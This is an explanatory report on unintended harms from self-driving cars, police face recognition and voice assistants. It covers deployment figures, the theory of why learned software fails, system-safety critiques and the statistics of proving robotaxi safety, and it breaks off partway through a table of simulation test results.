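# Inadvertent harm from self-driving cars, face recognition and voice assistants: the evidence and how safety is assured

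## The three systems and what counts as inadvertent harm

Self-driving cars, face recognition systems and voice assistants are everyday products of machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's behaviour to large sets of examples instead of writing it rule by rule. A self-driving car steers and brakes in traffic. A face recognition system estimates how alike two faces are. People use it to unlock their phones, and police forces use it to search for suspects. A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, answers spoken questions and carries out requests. Learned software took over these jobs because it does them far better than hand-written rules did. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports that deep learning (machine learning with large, many-layered networks) cut the error rate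 on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the objects in photographs, from 26 percent to under 3 percent.

All of these products have also hurt people unintentionally. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, police have arrested innocent people after false face recognition matches, and smart speakers have recorded conversations in people's homes that nobody addressed to them. Inadvertent harm means injury, loss of liberty, loss of privacy or other serious damage that neither the maker nor the user of a system intended. Safety assurance means showing with evidence that a system is safe enough to use, and keeping that evidence valid after release. It differs greatly between industries. Robotaxi companies can calculate crashes per mile driven. For face recognition, there are many error rates from laboratory tests but few from use on the street. Most of what is known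 about voice assistants comes from outside testers and complaints.

### From sensor readings to steering

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead who is moving left. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Those estimates depend on physics and, as the National Academies point out, on social conventions. For example, a driver who slows at a junction may be giving way. Planning software picks a path and a speed that keep the car clear of the predicted positions, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking commands. Some newer designs merge several of these stages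 into one large network, which makes it harder to locate the fault after a crash.

An error early in the cycle carries through to the end. In the Uber crash, a pedestrian was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The perception software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, which delayed the braking.

People often confuse two kinds of "self-driving" car that assign responsibility differently. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, classes this as Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, and nobody in the car is responsible for supervising it. Waymo's robotaxis work this way (Level 4). The set conditions are the roads, weather,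 speeds and times for which the maker has approved the system. Engineers call them the "operational design domain", but this report uses "operating conditions". Level 3 falls between the two. The car drives itself in certain circumstances and the person may look away, but must take over when the car signals. As of 2025, Mercedes offered this in California and Nevada.

A perception error in a Level 2 car leads to a collision only if the driver also fails to catch it, but a robotaxi carries nobody whose job is to catch such errors. The crash record of one is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the other.

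### From a photograph to a list of names

POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, breaks face recognition into three steps. Software finds the face in an image, turns its features into a template (a list of numbers), and compares that template with others. Training adjusts the software until photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers do not correspond to descriptions such as "wide nose" or "grey eyes", so nobody can check a template by reading it.

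The comparison yields a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system reports a match. A false match links photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also misses more true ones, as UK police found in 2024. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, had found that the police's search algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups. Police raised the threshold, and correct matches fell along with false ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council told forces of the change in November and lowered the threshold again later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026).

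A phone that unlocks with its owner's face performs one-to-one verification. It compares a new image with a single stored template to check whether they show the same person. A police search is one-to-many, which means the software compares the new image with every template in a gallery, the stored set of face photographs. For UK forces, that gallery is the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to Russell Webster, a crime policy blogger citing the same parliamentary briefing.

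The number of false matches in a face search grows with the size of the gallery. If software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f* per comparison, a search through *N* strangers' templates returns about *N × f* false matches. At an invented rate of one in a million, a stranger who picks up a phone will almost never unlock it, but the same software at the same threshold would return 16 or 17 wrong people from a search of 16.5 million records. Real systems are less simple, partly because operators set stricter thresholds for large galleries, but a low error rate in verification still does not guarantee a low one in search. A false match in verification harms the phone's owner by letting a stranger in, while a false match in a search can point the police at a person who was never near the crime.

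The UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes several kinds of search. In a retrospective search, police take an image from a source such as a security camera or video doorbell and compare it with photographs taken on arrest. In a live deployment, cameras in a public place compare the face of everyone who walks past with a watchlist of wanted people. Officers in South Wales and Gwent can also photograph someone they have stopped and check the face through a mobile app.

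Face recognition software returns possible matches, but police officers make any arrests. After a retrospective search, a trained operator reviews the returned images, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. How well this check works depends on how strong they think a match is as evidence. The police inspectorate found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries (HMICFRS, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, 2026).

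### From sound to action

A voice assistant's microphone stays on. A small program in the speaker continually scores how closely the latest sound matches the wake word, the phrase that starts the assistant, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". When the score passes a threshold, the device starts to record and usually sends the audio to the company's servers. Speech recognition software then converts the audio into the most likely sequence of words, other software interprets the request, and the assistant replies or acts. A false accept is a recording that starts when nobody has said the wake word, which can happen in response to television dialogue.

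Designers of the older, command-based assistants listed the possible requests in advance, such as "set a timer for" plus a length of time, and the assistant apologised if a request wasn't on the list. Since 2025 the large companies have been moving to language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, word by word. Amazon's version is Alexa+. The Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) describes its launch in Japan in October 2026, where an Amazon manager asked it for rainwear suggestions, had it put the second item in her shopping cart, and then asked for a table for four at her favourite restaurant.

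Older, command-based assistants mostly failed by not understanding the user. A language model nearly always produces an answer, but the answer can be fluent and false. The National Academies, for example, mention medical summaries that contained made-up information. An assistant that can shop and book can also make unintended purchases when it misunderstands a request.

### What "self-learning" amounts to

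These "self-learning" products mostly learn before release, on the company's computers, and their software then stays the same until somebody changes it. Companies collect recordings from the field, retrain the software on them, test the result and send out an update. A robotaxi that has a near miss will drive no differently the next day unless engineers have changed its software.

The National Academies describe a drone race that shows this limit. A drone with learned control software beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the course slightly, the human pilots won easily because the drone's training did not carry over. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions in which it is used.

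Some phones update the owner's face template as the face ages, and Alexa+ stores its users' preferences. These are partial exceptions because they change the data stored about one person but not the underlying network.

Updates can be frequent or very slow, and when they are slow, a known fault can stay in service for a long time. The UK's national police face search dates from 2013 and was upgraded in 2021, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, a government test summary. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm by December 2025, but police were still waiting for it to be introduced in November 2026.

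Fast updates carry a risk of their own, because a new fault reaches every copy at once. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tell a fictional story about it. A robotaxi company sends its whole fleet an update that brakes for human faces. City buses happen to be carrying advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face on them, and thousands of collisions follow. The engineers in the story had tested the feature, on a test range where the only faces belonged to people. This is why safety assurance cannot end at release: a test result belongs to one version of the software, in the conditions of the test. (Arnold and Toner use "assurance" more narrowly, for the ability to monitor and control a system while it runs.)

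### Harm, misuse, attack and disappointment

Arnold and Toner separate accidents from deliberate misuse, and they count false arrests after inaccurate face recognition as accidents. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* (2026) reports that a New York police investigator got a fire department official to run a face search on a pro-Palestinian demonstrator, which a judge later found breached police policy. This was misuse, whether or not the match was right. Attacks, in which someone tampers with a system's input, are also intentional. Researchers showed in 2018 that a few well-placed stickers could make image recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If a car misread a stop sign because of snow and someone got hurt, the harm would be inadvertent.

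Harm can be inadvertent even when it was foreseen. A company may know that its software will sometimes fail and release it anyway, perhaps because, as Arnold and Toner observe, competitors are willing to move quickly. The resulting injuries are still inadvertent, though a court may well find the company negligent. The same applies to injuries caused by a driver who reads messages while an assistance system steers.

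The definition excludes ordinary disappointments, such as a voice assistant playing the wrong song or robotaxis annoying other drivers by taking up public charging stations in San Diego County, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Many crashes hardly qualify as harm either. Around 80 percent of the Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 caused no apparent injury, so a count of crashes is much larger than a count of harms.

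The typical harm from self-driving cars is a collision, which may injure a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone in another vehicle, none of whom chose to ride in a robotaxi. Police forces use face recognition, and its errors harm other people. *Facial recognition in policing* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists wrongful intervention, accusation and arrest among the consequences of a false match. Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, spent nearly ten hours in custody in January 2026 after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* (2026). Live deployments expose many more people to a smaller risk. In three operations in August 2026, cameras in Suffolk recorded 82,590 passing faces, and the force reported four arrests.

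Voice assistants more often harm their own users, by giving bad advice or failing to understand them. Misunderstanding a request for music may be trivial, but Amazon presented Alexa+ in Japan as a way to help older people confirm that they have taken their medicine, where a misheard sentence matters more. Unwanted recordings can also include guests or children who never agreed to be recorded.

### How far and how fast they have spread

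In 2021 Arnold and Toner wrote that AI had been used mostly in lower-stakes applications such as speech recognition, and much less in driving. Robotaxi use has grown quickly since. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (2026), which relays the technology site TechCrunch. Citing the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state. Hubbard adds that nearly half of the miles carry no passenger.

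A self-driving car can hit a cyclist as easily when it is empty as when it carries passengers. Counting rides leaves out empty miles, so it understates exposure, the amount of use that harms are divided by to get a rate. Miles are the better measure, and Waymo (2026) reported that its cars drove over 4 million a week in March.

Police face search has grown more slowly. Biometric Update reported in November 2026 that UK police forces and other law enforcement bodies now request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, up from around 250,000 in 2024. New York's police ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025.

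Language models reached voice assistants largely through devices that people already owned. Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that by October 2026 Alexa+ was free to all Amazon Prime members on Echo speakers, tablets, the app and the web. In Japan, Amazon counted nearly 30 billion exchanges with Alexa in three years and over 2.6 billion actions on household devices in the latest year, figures repeated in the report of the Japanese launch. A fault affecting one exchange in a million would have occurred about 30,000 times in Japan over those three years.

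## Theory: why learned software causes harm nobody intended

A fault that appears once in a million uses can survive careful training and testing. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, explain why, starting from a general engineering definition of safety that applies to toys and industrial plants as well as software. Under this definition, making a system safe means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes.

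An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its effect on people is severe enough. Society sets that threshold, and people tolerate far more deaths on the roads than in airliners. Risk is the expected severity, calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This requires known probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that leaves even the probabilities unclear. A robotaxi company that has recorded a million left turns can estimate how often one ends in a collision, but it has no data for a similar estimate about street parades with horses if its cars have never encountered one.

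Varshney and Alemzadeh keep this distinction, though some decision theorists reject it because anyone can put a probability on anything, including a parade. Keeping it seems right for engineering purposes. The probability for left turns comes from counting, so more counting would expose a mistake in it. Training the software on more left turns would never correct the probability for the parade, which comes from somebody's judgement.

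### What training minimises

Training is a search through a huge family of possible programs for one that makes small errors on the examples. The quantity that engineers minimise is the average loss:

average loss = (1/*m*) × [*L*(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*h*(*x*ₘ), *y*ₘ)]

Here *m* is the number of examples, *x* is an input such as a camera image, *y* is the correct answer for it (say, "pedestrian") and *h*(*x*) is the program's answer. The loss *L* is a penalty for the gap between the two answers. If *L* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is the error rate. With enough examples from the conditions in which people will use the program, the average loss on those examples is close to the average loss in use. Varshney and Alemzadeh count this as a strength, since training automatically lowers the probability of harm, but they give four reasons why it is not enough.

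One cause is distribution shift, which occurs when software is used on data that differ from its training data. The National Academies cite diagnostic software that lost accuracy on images from MRI scanners other than those that produced its training data. Statisticians can correct for such a shift if they know how the data will differ, but often nobody can know this in advance.

Even data from the right conditions may also lack rare cases. The program still answers in those cases, relying on assumptions built into the family of programs, such as that similar inputs deserve similar answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. If the data contain one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar, the prediction for this person depends almost entirely on such assumptions.

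The loss does not measure harm to people. A plain error count gives the same weight to mistaking a plastic bag for a pedestrian, which makes a car stop for no reason, and mistaking a pedestrian for a plastic bag, which may kill someone. Engineers can penalise the worse mistake more heavily, but a car in traffic faces far too many possible outcomes for engineers to set a penalty for each. A penalty can also be based on the wrong measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

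Finally, a guarantee about average losses over the long run does not rule out much larger losses in a small number of cases. A face recognition system may have a low error rate, but an innocent person it wrongly matches in a police search can still spend time in custody.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose engineers train two pedestrian detectors that each err in 0.1 percent of cases (the numbers are invented). One errs equally often in all conditions. The other errs only in snow, where it is wrong half the time. Snow makes up 0.2 percent of the data, so the second detector's overall error rate is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. The two models have the same average loss, so training gives engineers no reason to prefer either.

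The company then expands to a colder city, where snow makes up 5 percent of driving. The even model still errs in 0.1 percent of cases, but the patchy model now errs in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent, 25 times as often as before, although nobody has changed the software.

A tester could have caught this by sorting the errors by weather. A random test of 10,000 images would contain about 20 with snow, and the patchy model would get about 10 of them wrong. The total alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because either model would make about 10 errors. If somebody has thought of a condition, it is easy to report results for it separately. It is harder to catch failures in conditions that nobody has thought to label, or that the test set doesn't contain. These might include an unusual camera angle in a face search, or the speech of someone who has had a stroke for a voice assistant.

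### What fast deployment changes

Suppose a car's software fails in a particular combination of circumstances that comes up once every 10 million miles on average. A company that tests the car for one million miles should expect to meet that combination 0.1 times. If encounters are independent, the chance of meeting none is *e* to the power of minus the expected count. Here that is *e* to the power −0.1, or about 90 percent, so even an honest test will probably miss the failure.

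It then installs the software in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and so meets the hazard every two and a half weeks. Waymo's mileage totals match that pace, rising from more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million by the end of June.

The hazard is no more frequent per mile than it was during the test, but a fleet that covers miles faster exposes more people to it before anyone can fix it. If engineers need three months after the first failure to find the cause and send out an update, the large fleet will encounter the hazard about five more times in that period. A pilot fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would take about two years to encounter it once, and probably wouldn't encounter it again during the three months of repair.

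A real car will have many rare hazards. If there are a hundred, each occurring about once in 10 million miles, the million-mile test would reveal nine or ten of them. The large fleet would meet the others about 36 times a week in total. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions "the one in a million events we navigate on a weekly basis". This is roughly what one would expect, because at 4 million miles a week, something that happens once in a million miles happens four times a week. These calculations assume that hazards arrive independently and at a steady rate, which is too optimistic. A snowstorm affects every car in a city at the same time, and a test in the dry season can miss a hazard that is common in winter.

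Fleets also expand into new conditions. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was expanding in areas from Los Angeles to Orlando within a single week in October 2026. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) set out a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, about twice the number the company later reported for spring 2026. If miles doubled with rides, the interval between encounters with the same hazard would fall to about nine days.

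How far does evidence from old places carry over to a new one? Waymo offers Atlanta as an encouraging case. In more than 5.4 million driverless miles there, its cars had 86 percent fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers. That is the company's own analysis, but it is evidence that performance can transfer. It is much weaker evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over those miles, and its cars had none. By the formula above, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time. (The number of miles needed to prove a fatality rate is larger still.)

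Software updates also weaken old evidence, because the earlier version drove those miles, and Waymo's fleet can drive a million miles on a new version in under two days. A company can still argue that the update was too small to matter, but that is an engineering argument that the mileage cannot settle. Outsiders are poorly placed to monitor the effects. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, warns that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

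The same calculation applies to face recognition searches and conversations with voice assistants, but their errors can be harder to notice. A crash usually leaves a damaged car and often a report. When a voice assistant mishears a question about medicine, perhaps nobody notices, so the harm can grow with wider use while the fault remains largely hidden.

### Four strategies for reducing harm

Varshney and Alemzadeh adapt four strategies from other branches of engineering to learned software. They discuss self-driving cars but not face search or voice assistants, so the examples for those two are illustrations.

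Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by building an airship without hydrogen. For learned software, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models simple enough for people to read, and inputs causally connected to the outcome. In the IBM project, readable rules showed that some predictions relied on contracts requiring staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern would not hold in future. Explaining a complex network afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the network applies.

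By this standard they knew of no inherently safe self-driving car, and the industry has hardly moved towards one. Waymo now recommends replacing many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. But makers and operators can also remove a hazard by limiting what a system does. A robotaxi company can keep its cars out of snow. A police force could delete photographs of unconvicted people from its face recognition gallery, so that a search cannot return them. The maker of a voice assistant can leave out the purchasing function, so that the assistant cannot buy the wrong thing.

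A safety reserve is a margin, such as a bridge's capacity to hold several times the expected load. The counterpart in training is to choose a model by its worst case over a range of conditions. Let *θ* stand for what the engineers don't know, such as the share of driving that will take place in snow. Let *R*(*h*, *θ*) be the expected loss of model *h* under that condition, and *R*\*(*θ*) the lowest expected loss any model could reach. Engineers then look for the model whose largest value of *R*(*h*, *θ*) − *R*\*(*θ*) over those conditions is smallest.

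This criterion distinguishes between the two pedestrian detectors, which average loss could not do. If the share of snow can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 5 percent, and a perfect detector is possible, the worst case is 0.1 percent for the even model and 2.5 percent for the patchy one. Using this criterion may make the average loss worse. Somebody must also choose the range of *θ*, and the criterion offers no protection in conditions outside that range.

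Overlapping sensors are a physical reserve of the same kind. Waymo combines cameras and lidar with radar, which still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view. In face search, a police force could create a reserve by limiting unequal harm from false matches. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that the expected harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. The maker of a voice assistant could set the wake word threshold higher than tests in a quiet room require, to leave room for television noise.

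Under a strategy called "safe fail", a system does no harm when it stops working, like an electrical fuse. Learned software can have a "reject option", so that it gives no answer when its confidence is low. Face search software could return no names for a badly blurred image, and a voice assistant could read an order back before placing it.

Software that sorts inputs into categories is usually least confident about inputs near the boundary between two categories. Where there were no training examples, the position of that boundary is little more than an assumption, so the software can be confident but wrong about an input far from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person always examine rare combinations, whatever the confidence score.

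Waymo has added a separate layer of software that checks every path the car proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that violates them. This layer is also partly learned, so it helps less the more often it fails in the same situations as the software it checks. Stopping can cause problems too. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports concern in San Francisco about stalled robotaxis that occasionally require help from the police or firefighters.

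Procedural safeguards are measures outside the product's core function, such as audits, training, warnings and publishing data for others to inspect. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include simulation of rare events. Waymo simulates traffic that reacts to its car, because in a replay of recorded traffic the other vehicles would not respond if the car swerved. Other procedural safeguards are a trained reviewer who checks each candidate in a face search, and a history of recordings that a smart speaker's owner can play back and delete.

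### Who has time to take over

Handing a difficult case to a person works only if the person has time to deal with it. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept manual intervention for decisions on long time scales. They argue that for decisions made in milliseconds, the only workable option is something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the machine in a reasonable manner. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, a car covers 60 metres in the two seconds that a surprised driver might need to look up and understand the scene. An investigator with a face match from a burglary can take days. Officers using live face recognition have more time than the driver but less than the investigator, because they must decide while the person is still nearby.

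Varshney and Alemzadeh list a switch to full control by the driver among the fail-safe mechanisms under consideration for cars. This is not quite consistent with their own argument, because the switch makes sense only if the car gives a long warning. Time is also not enough by itself, since experiments on human checking have found that people with plenty of time may still approve a wrong answer.

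### Which products count as hazardous

Varshney and Alemzadeh sort applications into three classes. Physical systems, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, act directly on the world. Decision aids advise people who make decisions about others, such as whether to grant parole or a loan. Information products recommend films, place advertisements or filter spam. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that errors in these products are "not typically safety hazards". A misplaced advertisement does no immediate severe harm. The companies behind such products can also train on billions of data points and experiment on millions of users, which leaves little uncertainty about average performance.

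Self-driving cars belong among the physical systems, but not everything Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote about that class still applies to them. A fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles has a well-measured rate of common crashes. The remaining uncertainty is about rare events and new conditions.

Police face search is an unusual decision aid. Decision aids often have only a few possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, but a search of the UK's national database can point to any of millions of people. Unlocking a phone with face recognition involves no human decision-maker and is closer to an information product.

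Of the three technologies, voice assistants fit the theory least well. One that only answered trivia questions would be an information product, and its mistakes would rarely matter. But a speaker that records a private conversation causes harm immediately, and an assistant that helps people confirm they have taken their medicine can contribute to physical injury. Assistants that run on language models can also give an unlimited variety of replies, so their range of outcomes is more like a car's than a spam filter's.

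The argument from scale does not justify the classification either. Billions of exchanges give a company a precise average, but that average can be excellent even if the software fails most people with slurred speech, just as the patchy model seemed to work until it snowed. And if the company measures completed requests, its data will not show that someone missed a dose of medicine.

### Accidents of whole systems

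The explanations so far concern the model and its data, but an older tradition traces the problem to organisations and to how the parts of a system interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can intervene. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains, he thought reorganisation would not help, because decentralising loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising does the reverse. Robotaxi fleets are tightly coupled in one respect, their shared software. Kroll and colleagues mention a precedent outside AI, in which faulty updates to a popular security program shut down computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

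Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped found the field of system safety, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. Designers should therefore look for such states and rule them out, instead of only making each part fail less often. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to learned software.

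Suppose face search software returns the most similar face in the gallery, a reviewer correctly confirms that the two faces look alike, and an officer arrests the person. Every part of the process has met its specification, but the arrest is wrong because nobody was assigned to check where the person was at the time of the crime.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare the technical view with real cases, including the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, which the National Academies present as a failure of perception software. Raji and Dobbe note that the car was a test vehicle, which everyone expected to make mistakes, and that its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, blamed an inadequate safety culture. Raji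 and Dobbe conclude that, in reports, such failures are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction".

The two camps also interpret a 2016 Tesla crash differently. Joshua Brown died when the Tesla he was driving on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. Varshney and Alemzadeh (who wrongly say that the truck driver died) attribute the crash to an extremely rare combination of a high, white truck and a bright sky. But the NTSB, which Dobbe quotes, found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing the Tesla's path". Such crossings are common. If the designers knew of this limit, the crash is a poor example of epistemic uncertainty and a better example of a known weakness that the maker left drivers to cover, in a car whose design let them stop paying attention for long periods.

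Kroll and colleagues identify commercial pressure as another cause. They argue that organisations often make up time on late projects by cutting safety margins. They also describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by telling regulators that it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's terms, Boeing applied evidence from one set of conditions to another, and commercial pressure led it to treat that evidence as sufficient.

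Most of the technical account probably still holds. Kroll and colleagues themselves call component testing necessary, though insufficient. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe learned software as one part of a larger social and technical system, and their procedural safeguards are largely organisational. In the Uber crash, either a correct and timely classification of the pedestrian or an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, so asking which failure was the "real" cause is not very useful. Raji and Dobbe's "hardly ever" is also too strong a claim to rest on a handful of illustrative cases. Both car crashes they cite involved a person whose job was to supervise, and a robotaxi has no such person.

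Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" have also responded to Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. They observe that some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident, through constant training, redundancy and a culture in which people stay alert to small problems. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two positions by taking time into account. An organisation starts out disciplined, a good record makes it complacent, and everyday practice drifts away from the written procedures until a sudden demand exposes the gap. An inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if the expected wait is longer than the life of the system. That is less reassuring for a robotaxi fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, which is nearly five human lifetimes of driving.

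## Tests of self-driving cars before release

A company needs evidence that a car is safe before letting it drive unsupervised. It can drive a test fleet in ordinary traffic and count what goes wrong, which works reasonably well for minor crashes. But deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet would have to drive for years before a record with no deaths was good evidence of safety. Developers therefore also use simulation, replays of crashes, test tracks and road driving under human supervision.

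### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet causes *λ* deaths per mile on average. Over *n* miles the expected number of deaths is *λn*, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−*λn*), the same formula that gave the odds of missing a rare hazard. Testers usually want a record so long that a fleet with rate *λ* would achieve it only 5 percent of the time:

exp(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

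If *λ* is the human death rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would produce such a record one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence, which does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

The best-known version of this calculation is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which the US research institute RAND published in 2016. They used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing ln 20 (2.996) by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles, which matches their figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

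The required distance has hardly changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles of testing. Newer figures cover only part of a year. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, a season when the rate is usually low, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the non-profit National Safety Council, separately estimates a rate of 1.12, or 267 million miles. The distance varies more between states. NHTSA's estimated rates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the same test could take 637 million miles in the first and 188 million in the second.

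All of these figures assume a perfect record. One death during the test would raise the requirement at the 2025 rate to about 431 million miles. Passing the test shows only that a fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference.

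Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Kalra and Paddock's example was Google's 55 test cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive that far without a death almost 99 percent of the time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, could now cover 272 million miles in about 68 weeks. But its cars would be carrying passengers on public roads, so the evidence would come after release, when a bad result would mean that people had already died. The software would also change during those 68 weeks.

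Test driving can reveal more about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive at least 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that the rate is 20 percent lower would take 161 million miles.

### Simulated traffic

In a simulation, the driving software runs on a computer and reacts to virtual traffic. Engineers can measure how often it crashes, how hard it brakes and how close it comes to other road users, and they can run many copies at once without endangering anyone. Testing in simulated ordinary traffic is still slow, because virtual drivers who behave like real ones rarely do anything dangerous.

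Importance sampling speeds up simulated testing by making dangerous behaviour more common and then correcting the result. Suppose that on real roads one passing car in 100,000 cuts in dangerously, and that the self-driving car crashes in a fifth of those cases (the numbers are invented). The true rate is then two crashes per million passing cars, so an ordinary simulation would produce about one crash for every 500,000 passing cars. If the simulator makes one car in ten cut in dangerously, 1,000 passing cars produce about 20 crashes. Cut-ins are now 10,000 times too frequent, so each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash, and the estimate is still two per million.

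The correction depends on knowing how common the behaviour is. If dangerous cut-ins happen ten times as often as the engineers assumed, their estimate of crashes from cut-ins will be a tenth of what it should be. The simulator also cannot exaggerate a hazard that nobody has built into it.

### The Michigan assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) assesses Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system that many researchers use. Most of the assessment took place in a simulated copy of Mcity, a University of Michigan test site in Ann Arbor with streets, traffic lights and roundabouts. The simulated tests were set in daylight and dry weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

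One part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. To build the cut-in test, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of traffic recordings and looked at how hard people had braked. They graded possible test cases by the braking needed to avoid a collision. High-risk cases required braking as hard as in the most extreme 1 percent of human responses. The team dropped trivial cases and cases that no observed human could have handled, and sampled the high-risk ones most densely. The software drove each case three times. It failed a case if it collided in any run, and failed the skill if it failed any case.

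Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14. It obeyed traffic lights, followed other cars, and coped with cut-ins, with vehicles drifting over from the next lane, with a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane and with pedestrians on a crossing. It failed the other eight:

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
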